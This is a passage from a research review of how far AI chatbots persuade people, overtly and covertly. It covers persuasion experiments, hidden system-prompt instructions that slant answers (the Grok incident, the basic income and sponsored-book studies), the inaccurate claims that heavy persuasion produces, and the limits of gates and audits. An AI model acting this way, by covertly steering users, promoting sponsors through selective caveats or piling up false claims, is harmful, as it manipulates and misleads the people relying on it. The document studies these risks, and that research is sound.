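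Software can use many proxies for accumulated influence. It can cap the minutes or messages per day, refuse certain topics, or display the break reminders that some laws require. A gate can enforce all of these rules because each depends on a fact about one record, such as "the user has sent 100 messages today."

But these proxies are worse than Schneider's because they can let violations through. His stand-in rules are strictly tougher than the originals, so they block too much but never miss a violation. A time limit on chats blocks harmless use, such as three hours of Spanish practice, and still misses ten minutes of bad advice to someone about to sign a contract. In the study of persuasion about universal basic income, one openly persuasive conversation moved opinion far more than eight weeks of covert steering. A rule that counted weeks of use would have stopped the weaker influence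 and allowed the stronger one. The only proxy that guarantees no influence is to prevent the assistant from talking to anyone.

Li and colleagues also doubt that limiting conversation length would be enough. Shorter sessions will not correct a mistaken assumption that an assistant has stored about a user, and it is better to ask the user whether the assumption is right. If the assistant has a hidden commercial reason for its advice, the developer should disclose or remove it.

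A proxy is more effective when it targets how the influence works. Clarkson and Schneider observe that a cap on each response time is an enforceable substitute for a limit on the average. For the slanted model, the equivalent rule would require every answer about the policy to present both sides. If the software could accurately judge whether an answer did so, the slant would largely disappear. But answers would be worse for people who want something else, such as a student who has asked for the best case for one side, and on questions where the evidence favours one answer.

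### The last step belongs to the user

Influence that builds up through conversation often leads to a discrete act, such as a bank transfer or a letter of resignation. A gate could in principle block that act, but the assistant's developer rarely controls it.

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) revised Schneider's theory by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from actions that it can only observe. For example, a monitor can block all logins for three minutes after it observes a failure, because it controls logins, but it cannot guarantee that a delivery follows a request within three minutes, because it does not control time. The assistant's gate cannot prevent a user's resignation, and can observe it only if the user mentions it.

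Someone other than the user may control the act, as when a bank delays a transfer and asks the customer to confirm it. But the customer will confirm it, because by then they want to make the transfer. To refuse anyway, the bank would have to overrule an adult's decision about their own money because it suspects the idea came from a chatbot. That may be right in cases of fraud, where the bank can point to a lie, but it is much harder to justify when the person has only had many conversations that leaned the same way. And where a system asks someone to approve its actions, that person can also be persuaded.

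LaPosta, in *Echo Systems and the Consequence Boundary* (2026), proposes a threshold for delegating authority to "high-rapport" systems, meaning chatbots that are responsive enough for people to become attached to them and trust them too much. Below the threshold, a system may advise, but it may not take irreversible actions unless people hold the keys that authorise them. To cross it, a system must demonstrate three things:

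- *Persistent identity*: it remains the same accountable unit through restarts and updates.
- *Internal tension*: it keeps to its constraints under pressure, without reminders.
- *Internalised consequence*: violations carry lasting penalties that the operator cannot erase without leaving a trace.

The test for internal tension writes 30 tempting prompts in five framings each and runs every version after each of three fresh starts, for a total of 450 trials. These numbers are provisional, and LaPosta recommends stricter settings for fields such as medicine and law.

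The proposal is a reasonable way to decide when a persuasive system may act by itself. It does much less to limit persuasion, because it deliberately covers delegation and excludes personal reflection and journaling with a chatbot. It also treats advice as the safer role because people review advice before they act on it. But LaPosta argues in the same paper that rapport makes people check less, and that knowing they are talking to an AI does not protect them. The users closest to a chatbot may therefore be the least protected by reviewing its advice.

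Courts can still hold a company responsible for what its chatbot tells people. Air Canada's chatbot promised a bereavement discount that did not exist, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. LaPosta recounts that a Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and held the airline responsible. That case depended on one false statement that anyone could quote. The user in the opening case kept full control throughout and has no such statement to bring to a tribunal.

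## How far one openly persuasive conversation moves opinion

Gates that block discrete actions cannot limit conversational influence, so the strength of that influence matters. Researchers have measured it best for overt persuasion, in which a model openly argues for a position.

### The standard experiment

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran the largest experiments of this kind for *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, which appeared in *Science* in 2025. They paid British adults to take part, and each session followed the same steps:

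1. The participant rates their agreement with statements about a political issue on a scale from 0 to 100.
2. Software randomly assigns them either to a model with instructions to argue for a set position or to a control group, which has no persuasive conversation.
3. People in the first group chat with the model for two to ten turns.
4. Everyone rates the same statements again.

The effect is the difference in average final agreement between the two groups. The researchers adjust for each person's first rating, which makes the estimate more precise.

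The team collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people, who discussed 707 issues with 19 models. On average, a persuasive conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points. Conversations lasted about nine minutes, although participants could have stopped after two turns for the same fee.

Papers in this field often call such results percentage points, but they are points on a rating scale, so a ten-point shift does not mean that one person in ten changed sides. Velez and colleagues, for example, found a shift of 21 percentage points after one open conversation, but this was only about 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100. If many people start near the middle, a modest shift on the scale moves a lot of them to the other side.

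### What makes a model more persuasive

Larger models were slightly more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that using ten times as much computing power in training adds 1.6 points to a model's persuasive effect. Post-training, which shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from general text, can matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o, about the same size but with different post-training, differed by 3.5 points, more than the 3.2 points expected from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

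The researchers also tried to train models specifically to persuade. Teaching them to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations made no significant difference. A reward model, which predicts how much each possible reply will shift the listener's opinion, worked better. At every turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one with the highest score. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3 that open-source models achieved without it, but only about 0.6 points for leading commercial models. In the best case, post-training increased persuasiveness by 51 per cent. The reward model also made Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-source model, at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so someone without a large developer's resources could build a highly persuasive model.

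The models' instructions also affected how far they moved opinion. Models told to present facts and evidence moved it by 10.6 points, 27 per cent more than the 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques well regarded by human campaigners were less persuasive than that basic instruction, including appeals to the listener's moral values and "deep canvassing", which begins by drawing out the person's own views at length.

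Personalisation added just 0.4 points, and no method of personalising added more than one. The models received the participant's first rating and the reasons for it, and in some versions also facts such as age and party. The result is somewhat reassuring about tailored propaganda, but this is much less information than an assistant may learn about someone over several months.

The evidence conflicts on whether conversation itself helps. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a 200-word message from GPT-4.5 moved opinion by 6.9 points and that a conversation with it moved opinion by 3.6 points more. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear advantage. In two experiments with 3,681 Americans, GPT-4 challenged people's views on immigration or on politics in the classroom. It used one of four methods:

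- a single generic message
- a single message tailored to the person
- a six-turn argument
- a six-turn "motivational interview", which encouraged people to find their own reasons to change.

Most of these moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 points, and neither tailoring nor interaction clearly beat the generic message. The experiments were large enough to detect a difference of about two points, so they would probably have detected an advantage of 3.6 points.

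One possible explanation is that Argyle and colleagues kept the core arguments much the same across the four methods. If conversation persuades mainly by letting a model introduce more facts, then a conversation that uses the same arguments as a good message should persuade little more than the message does. The motivational interview, in which the model offered no new information, was often the weakest method.

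### Voters, campaign adverts and champion debaters

Opinions about famous politicians are harder to move. For a 2025 study in *Nature*, Lin and colleagues recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election to chat with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Vargiu and Nai's commentary on the study, *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025), puts the effect at 2 to 3 points out of 100. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that Harris voters moved almost four points towards Trump and Trump voters 2.3 points towards Harris, but that few changed how they planned to vote.

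The same method, tested on 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their 2025 elections, moved opponents of a candidate by about 10 points. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that the largest shift occurred among 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelics. People who knew less about politics were easier to persuade. A conversation may therefore shift opinion most on questions people have not thought much about.

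Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with campaign adverts in two experiments, which tested seven models on 19,145 people. In the first, chatbots raised the share of people who thought illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video advert of 30 to 60 seconds. When the chatbots argued against a higher minimum wage, the effect was 13.6 percentage points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for an advert. The second comparison is weaker because the video failed to play, so the researchers adapted the advert's figure from an earlier study.

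The second experiment used newer models and had them argue against each participant's existing view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest effect, at 18.7 percentage points, followed by GPT-5 at 15.6, Gemini 3 at 14.7 and Grok 4 at 11.8. All these results are based on the share of people who support a policy, so they look bigger than results on a 0-to-100 scale.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), by some of the same researchers, had found an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no more persuasive than a short advert. Newer models seem to be more persuasive than the advert, but a seven-turn conversation takes several minutes, so this does not show that chatbots are more persuasive per minute than advertising.

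*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested the models against stronger persuaders, including 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, 4.6 points less than the models did. Professional canvassers moved it 5.9 points less than the models.

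The debaters practised against the AI and could see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations, but this coaching improved their results by only one point, which was not statistically significant. Limiting the AI to human length and speed made much more difference, and it then did no better than the coached debaters. Without those limits, it wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, whereas a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54.

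The format suited the models because everyone communicated in text, nobody could paste in prepared material, and the people talking were strangers. A friend or a doorstep canvasser might be more persuasive.

### More claims, less accuracy

The slowed-down model also made fewer factual claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Hackenburg and colleagues think this largely explains why it lost its advantage. In their earlier study of 19 models, they called the number of checkable claims in a conversation its *information density*. Each extra claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion, and information density accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness between experimental conditions. In the contests with debaters, the number of claims closely predicted how persuasive each group was, whether human or AI.

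None of these experiments changed only the number of claims. Telling a model to use facts also changes its tone, and limiting its speed also shortens its replies. Chen and colleagues found that the instruction to use facts did not make models more persuasive overall. It seemed to help Claude and Grok slightly, but it cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 to 11.0 percentage points. They also had an AI rate 4,790 transcripts for persuasion techniques. Naming sources and numbers had almost no association with attitude change, while urging people to do something specific, such as signing a petition, had the strongest. That last association may be misleading, since a model may be more likely to urge action when the person already seems convinced. Still, the model that supplies the most facts will not always be the most persuasive.

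More claims usually meant less accuracy. An automated check in Hackenburg and colleagues' study of 19 models rated 81 per cent of claims as accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 62 per cent accurate when instructed to use facts and 78 per cent accurate under other instructions. The reward model also made open-source models slightly less accurate. David Rand, who worked on this study and the one on voters, told Science News that if a chatbot needs many facts, "you eventually are going to run out of good ones".

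This suggests that falsehoods are a by-product of heavy persuasion and not the reason it works. When the researchers tested this by telling one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive.

Conversations that combine persuasion with inaccurate claims can still mislead people badly. The researchers used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations it predicted would be most persuasive. These moved opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed. They contained an average of 22.5 claims each, of which 30 per cent were inaccurate. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in an average conversation.

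People were poor at noticing inaccurate claims. In the contests with debaters, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether listeners thought the persuader had lied (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one).

A model loses little persuasive power by being accurate when the evidence supports its position, as with the truthful debunking chatbot of Costello and colleagues. But telling a model to be truthful does not always work. Lin and colleagues told their models to stick to facts, and in all three countries the models supporting right-leaning candidates still made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones.

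A model can also refuse to argue. In a study by Costello and colleagues, GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories. On ordinary political issues, however, a model declined to take the assigned side in just one conversation in Chen and colleagues' second experiment. Developers would have trouble forbidding such arguments without also making the model refuse a student who wants to hear the best case against a minimum wage.

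### Doubt, conviction and action

Models seem to weaken political views more easily than they strengthen them. Sevi and Mekik, in *AI Undermines Political Conviction More than It Reinforces It*, report an experiment in which 1,293 adults discussed issues such as housing and immigration with GPT-4 over three rounds. When GPT-4 challenged their views, their confidence fell by about 4 percentage points, and the effect was still present 10 to 21 days later. When it tried to reinforce their views, the results were less reliable. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, apparently about the same experiment, reports no evidence of strengthening. This may be partly because people who are already confident have little room to become more so. Lin and colleagues similarly found that a chatbot supporting a voter's own candidate had little effect.

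A chatbot can influence people who already agree with it by getting them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), models asked people in the UK to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. Signing required them to enter their name and email address on a separate website. The conversation raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Signing rose mainly among people who already supported the cause, while attitudes changed mainly among those who did not.

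This result is more relevant to the opening case than most findings on attitudes, because the person was already considering resigning when the assistant endorsed the plan. But leaving a job is a much bigger step than signing a petition.

Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the versions of the chatbot that changed attitudes most were not the ones that collected the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, but with so few combinations the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. Comparing the strategies is more informative. Telling the chatbot to supply facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for producing signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of techniques.

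Facts about what an action will achieve can still persuade people to take it. In the last contest with canvassers, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what donations accomplish, increased the average gift by about 21p, compared with about 7p for canvassers from a firm that had previously raised money for the charity.

### How long the effect lasts

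Much of the effect fades within a month, but not all of it. In the study of 19 models, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month. In the study of American voters, Vargiu and Nai report that about a third remained after a month. In a side experiment by Velez and colleagues, paid participants discussed social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably. The effect was 0.17 SD at first and 0.10 SD three weeks later, so about 60 per cent remained.

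The longest follow-up comes from the contests with debaters and canvassers. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 people rated the same political issues five to ten months after their conversations. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The conversation about Save the Children had no detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

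Persuasion seems to fade quickly at first and then more slowly, although the studies used different models and issues. If 60 per cent of an effect disappeared every month, about 1 per cent would remain after five months and practically nothing after ten, but the follow-up found that 14 per cent remained.

This persistence is also evidence that people had really changed their minds. Participants who agreed with a chatbot only to please the researchers would have had little reason to remember and repeat that answer many months later.

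For harm that accumulates, the effect of talking to the same assistant every day matters more than the effect of one conversation. A new conversation might renew a fading effect, add to it or make no difference, and one-off experiments cannot show which.

### What the design cannot show

These experiments measure the effect of a persuasive conversation but not how often one would happen. The researchers choose the topic and pay people to discuss it, whereas few users of an ordinary chatbot raise any particular political issue. Velez and colleagues, who found that covert steering had little effect, therefore argue that survey experiments probably overstate the political risk.

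Participants also have fewer ways to resist persuasion than ordinary users. They can often end the chat early, but only ordinary users can switch to a competitor's chatbot when they find one pushy, which gives companies a reason to avoid annoying them. Ordinary users also hear from the other side, as when a voter who talks to a pro-Trump chatbot sees a Harris advert later that day.

Participants in the study by Lin and colleagues knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Without that warning, someone who asks an assistant for neutral advice may be less guarded.

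The experiments could also understate the influence of a familiar assistant. Participants talk to an unknown chatbot for a few minutes, while regular users may have received months of helpful answers from an assistant that remembers their problems. Some users may come to trust an assistant much as they trust a friend or doctor, who can persuade them in ways a stranger cannot.

These studies also cover a narrow range of subjects, mostly public policies, candidates, conspiracy theories and small donations. People have much more at stake in decisions about their own jobs and relationships. They also know more about these than about most policies, which might make them harder to persuade. But a chatbot's account of a quarrel between friends is much harder to check than its claims about the minimum wage, and it usually rests on one person's version of events.

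## Covert steering in ordinary use

On 14 May 2025, people who asked the chatbot Grok about baseball also received claims about violence against white South Africans. Elon Musk's company xAI develops Grok, which replies publicly to posts on the social network X. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) recounts that when a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics, Grok supplied them and then wrote about attacks on white farmers. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes a similar reply to a question about another player's salary.

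When a user asked why this kept happening, Grok replied that it was "instructed by my creators at xAI" to address the subject, according to SpaceDaily. A chatbot's account of its own instructions is poor evidence, but xAI confirmed part of it. *Elon Musk's AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa's racial* (Arab News, 2025) reports that the company blamed an "unauthorized modification" to Grok. Someone had changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation and that users normally don't see.

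A single edit to Grok's system prompt changed what the chatbot told people across X. Users noticed at once because the replies were public and absurdly off topic, and the replies stopped within hours. IT-Online reports that xAI then promised to publish Grok's system prompts. Publishing them would expose a similar edit in future, but not a slant that came from training.

A more careful operator would tell the model to wait until a subject came up and then slightly favor one side. This is covert steering, meaning hidden influence in conversations the user is having for another purpose.

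### Eight weeks of hints about basic income

Velez and colleagues tried the careful version in the field experiment described earlier. They built their own assistant, with web search, file uploads and a voice mode, and recruited users by emailing nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, of whom 4,423 enrolled. People who already used another assistant could import their preferences from a file. For four weeks the researchers paid participants to do tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims, so that they would be familiar with the assistant before any steering began. Average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

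In August 2026 the researchers randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups:

- *Covert steering* (1,422 people). For eight weeks, the assistant had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's own view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone without conditions.
- *Control* (1,106 people). The assistant had no such instruction.
- *One open conversation* (632 people). These people used the ordinary assistant for eight weeks and then had a single chat in which a model openly challenged their view.

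The hidden instruction told the model to watch for talk of jobs, money, taxes, automation or poverty. When one of these came up, the model could mention basic income in passing and add one or two sentences for or against it, at most once per conversation and only where it fitted. Other software deleted closing paragraphs that sounded forced. Participants earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations, but they chose what to talk about.

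The researchers expected nearly everyone in the first group to come across the topic of basic income. After five weeks, only a third had, so they made the same two changes for every group. On 9 September they added an economics story to each user's daily news digest, and on 16 September they began suggesting economic and financial topics on the home page. By the end, 60 per cent of the first group had seen at least one mention of basic income. At the earlier pace, reaching that share would have taken 11 more weeks.

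| Effect, in the direction the model argued | Eight weeks of covert steering | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations (95% confidence interval) | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Percentage points of support for $1,500 a month (95% confidence interval) | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (17 to 25) |

The covert effect only just passed the test for statistical significance the researchers registered in advance. Weekly surveys with a single question about basic income detected no effect in any week and no clear growth over time.

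### Why so little got through

Covert steering in ordinary use depends on the topic coming up naturally, a constraint that laboratory experiments remove. The assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of the steered group's conversations, even though Velez and colleagues had chosen the issue because it touches on so many everyday concerns. Everyday money and work topics made up 4.5 per cent of conversations on the platform, and economic problems 1.8 per cent. Other issues, such as immigration (0.3 per cent) and abortion (0.04 per cent), would have offered far fewer openings.

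The pattern is similar on a commercial assistant. The researchers cite figures from Anthropic for the last week of September 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections. About 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and in about 0.01 per cent the user asked for a voting recommendation.

But rarity does not explain everything. Among people who completed the final survey, the hidden instruction raised the share who had at least one conversation arguing the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If it affected nobody else, the average effect on the people it reached was:

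0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

This is still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, probably partly because the steered conversations contained less text about basic income. The sentences that named it came to 54 words in a typical steered conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. The arguments against basic income were also often half-hearted, since many began by acknowledging its benefits.

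Fading may be another reason. The effect was 0.10 SD among people who had given the assistant an opening within 24 hours of the final survey, and 0.06 SD among those who had done so within seven days. This comparison is only suggestive, because the researchers made it after seeing the results and people who discuss money the day before a survey may differ from those who don't. But it fits the rapid early fading in experiments on overt persuasion.

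The models were capable of much larger effects. In a test before the launch, one open conversation about basic income shifted paid participants' views by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek V3.2, the assistant's default model, and by 0.82 SD with Claude Sonnet 5, the optional model.

### How far the result reaches

Velez and colleagues conclude that a company that wanted to change many political views would have to argue openly, which is easier to regulate and more likely to drive users away. Their experiment is the best available evidence on hidden instructions about a single political issue, but its design made steering easier than it would normally be. Few Americans have firm views on basic income, and the researchers paid people to keep chatting and added features that created openings for steering. The effect would probably be smaller on a polarised issue in a heated election.

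The experiment is much weaker evidence about influence that accumulates. The instruction was in place for eight weeks, but people in the steered group had, on average, only 1.2 conversations in which the assistant argued its assigned side, and those arguments ran to a few sentences. Hardly anyone experienced steady, repeated persuasion.

The researchers tested whether more exposure produced a larger effect. They used each person's conversations from the first four weeks to predict how many openings that person would provide later. The third of users with the most predicted openings went on to have an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but the covert effect was no larger in the group with more. This counts against the effect simply building up with exposure, but the two groups differed by only about one short exchange over two months.

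A determined company could also go further than the researchers did, by training a model to be persuasive instead of relying on a restrained instruction, or by slanting its answers on many subjects at once. Velez and colleagues reply that a broad slant would give outside auditors more chances to detect it, which is true if someone is auditing. The result is also harder to interpret because participants knew that they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material, which could have put them on guard. The researchers cancelled a follow-up planned for four weeks later because the first effect was so small, and nobody knows whether it lasted.

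How often an assistant has a chance to steer a user also depends on the subject. Someone who consults an assistant every evening about a difficult friend gives it a chance every evening to influence how they see that friend, and it doesn't need to change the subject to do so.

### When the topic is already on the table

The social media pilot on the same platform shows how much the opening matters. Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with an assistant. A hidden instruction told the assistant either to argue that social media is good for mental health, without revealing that it was taking a side, or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.168 SD relative to the balanced one (95 per cent confidence interval 0.095 to 0.240), about five times the covert effect in the main experiment.

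That effect on general attitude fell to 0.10 SD after three weeks and to 0.03 SD after about nine, too small to distinguish from zero. But eight weeks after the first measurement, people who had talked to the slanted assistant were still about 0.1 SD less inclined to agree that scientists consider social media harmful. The researchers did not preregister the pilot, so it deserves less weight than the main experiment, but it had 2,922 respondents and the initial effect is clear.

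Writing assistants offer a more natural version of this situation, because someone drafting an opinion has already raised the topic. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a reply of at least five sentences to an online post about whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote unaided. The others used an editor that suggested how to continue whenever they paused, as email programs do. The suggestions came from GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, which had hidden instructions to argue that social media is good or, for another group, that it is bad.

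Both assistants made participants roughly twice as likely to argue the model's side. Convenience explains part of this, since people who finished quickly shifted more. But participants wrote 63 per cent of their sentences without help and took only 11.5 per cent entirely from the model. Those who spent four to six minutes on the task still wrote posts that leaned towards the model's side, by 0.34 SD compared with 0.5 SD overall.

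The effect carried over when participants were later asked for their own opinions. Among people with the favourable assistant, 45 per cent said social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of the control group. The favourable assistant moved opinion by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19. This is a modest shift from about six minutes of writing, though the researchers deliberately used strongly slanted models and asked the question in the same session.

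Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues also tested the idea on more contentious subjects, including the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of felonies. Their two experiments, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, had more than 2,500 participants. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, biased suggestions moved people almost half a point towards the model's position on a five-point scale. In the basic income experiment, the open conversation moved people half a point and the covert hints moved them a twentieth of a point. The issues and questions differ, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but steering people while they write an argument seems to be much closer in strength to overt persuasion than to passing hints.

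Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions also shifted views more than the same case presented as ready-made arguments. Its explanation is that people write the biased view themselves, and psychologists have long found that stating a position can change what a person believes. This can't be the full explanation, because even participants who used none of the suggested text moved towards the model's side. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the model accepted fewer of its suggestions, so one would expect those who ignored the suggestions to end up further from its position than the control group. Perhaps seeing a suggested sentence while deciding what to say is enough to make one line of thought easier to follow than another.

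Steering can also affect decisions. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), participants gave opinions on political topics and divided a budget among four areas of government, discussing both tasks with a version of GPT-3.5. Hidden text added to each of their messages gave the model a liberal slant, a conservative slant or no slant. The paper concludes that a slanted model can sway such choices. Accounting for participants' demographics made no significant difference to the results.

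However, the neutral model was an unusual baseline. On a standard political questionnaire, it declined to take a position on 76 per cent of the questions, while the conservative version declined 6 per cent and the liberal version none. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore come from talking to a model that argues at all, regardless of side.

### Assistants that favour a sponsor

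A shopper who asks an AI which product to buy has already invited a recommendation. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and Calvano, 2024) reports an early experiment in which a conversational model significantly shifted consumers' choices.

The most detailed evidence comes from *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), in which 2,012 American e-book readers chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 titles. Software secretly marked as sponsored a random fifth of the books it presented. One group used an ordinary search page that listed the sponsored books first. People in the other four groups each talked to one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, under instructions that differed by group.

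| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with an instruction to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with an instruction to promote them subtly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

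The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. By chance, people would have chosen a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time.

Talking to a chatbot made little difference unless the researchers had told the model to sell. That instruction had a large effect, which did not differ significantly between the five models. As with basic income, hiding the intent made persuasion weaker. But the subtle version still led to 18 percentage points more choices than the search page, so secrecy weakened persuasion far less when the user had already asked for a recommendation.

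In the transcripts, the models wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others. They also tended to attach caveats and warnings to the alternatives or describe them flatly, and these two habits predicted the choice of a sponsored book better than praise did. The researchers did not assign the techniques at random, so the link may not be causal. The models rarely fabricated information outright, so a filter that checked each reply for false statements would have passed most of these conversations.

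Among people who received an explicit warning label, 55.5 per cent chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2 per cent of those who saw no label. The difference was not statistically significant. Salvi and colleagues designed the experiment to detect differences of about ten points, so labels may have a modest benefit that the study was too small to confirm. The two groups also took part in different months, which could have affected the comparison.

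It is less clear whether this steering harmed anyone. After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. About a third kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. When the researchers then revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in the groups where the model had promoted sponsored books. That drop equals roughly one in seven of the people who had first chosen to keep their book.

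Someone steered to a different popular novel loses little. The same selective caveats would matter more in advice about a loan or a medical treatment, but this experiment covered only one session and one cheap product. It also assigned sponsorship at random, so it may understate how much a real advertiser could influence choices by promoting products to the people most likely to want them.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

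Advertising has given companies a reason to care about these results. OpenAI announced its plans for adverts in January 2026 and began showing them the following month to logged-in American adults on ChatGPT's free tier and its cheapest paid one. By the end of August, the adverts were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by late October adverts were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, and that more than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week.

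OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) says the company matches adverts to people using the topic of the current conversation, their past chats and their earlier responses to adverts, so someone looking for recipes may see an advert for a meal kit. Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026) adds that a language model interprets what the user wants across several turns, and that an auction helps decide what appears. Adverts carry a label and sit apart from the answer. During the test, OpenAI excluded them from conversations about health, mental health and politics, and from the accounts of people it believed to be under 18. The company says advertisers cannot see anyone's chats.

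OpenAI's most important promise about adverts is that they do not influence ChatGPT's answers. Like the rule for the scheduling assistant, it concerns information flow, so no single conversation can show whether OpenAI keeps it. The surest safeguard is again to keep the information, here the advertisers' identities, from the model that writes the answers. According to TechInformed's *OpenAI begins testing ads in ChatGPT in the US*, OpenAI says on its help pages that adverts run on separate systems from the chat model.

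If the separation holds, ChatGPT with adverts is more like the neutral chatbot in the book experiment, which barely changed what people chose, than the one that promoted sponsored titles. Outsiders mostly have to rely on OpenAI's assurance that it does. The company reported in March that adverts had no impact on its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed them. Those measures are useful for detecting annoyance, but they would not reveal biased answers. In the book experiment, people who talked to a chatbot were more satisfied than those who used search, even when the chatbot was steering them.

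It may also become harder to keep adverts separate from answers. OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that people might soon be able to ask an advert questions before deciding to buy. A model would then be discussing a sponsored product with someone who was close to a decision. Whether it mentioned a cheaper competitor, and how favourably, would depend on instructions the customer couldn't see.

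### What users notice

In the basic income experiment, people with the steered assistant rated it as slightly more biased (0.12 SD) and slightly more inclined to persuade them (0.13 SD) than the control group did. The difference in ratings between the open conversation and an apolitical chat was more than ten times as large. People with the steered assistant were also a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it, which Velez and colleagues see as a commercial deterrent. The deterrent looks weak so far, because they trusted the assistant as much as the control group did and sent about as many messages. But the researchers paid participants to stay, so the experiment could not show how many would have left.

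Fewer people seem to notice slanted writing help. Roughly three-quarters of the participants in the 2026 experiments called the biased suggestions reasonable and balanced. Naaman, who also worked on the 2023 study, says in AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) that co-writing "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded" because people experience it as expressing their own thoughts with some help.

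In the book experiment, only 22 per cent of people noticed any bias when the model promoted sponsored books freely, and 15 per cent did when it was subtle. Those who noticed were usually right about which books it had favoured, so the difficulty was in becoming suspicious at all. Ordinary conversations give people little reason for suspicion, because assistants constantly argue for things. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, audited everyday conversations and found that models used persuasive strategies in virtually all of them without being told to, mostly appeals to logic and numbers. This is not a sign of harm, since good advice includes reasons, but it means that a slanted recommendation looks much like an honest one.

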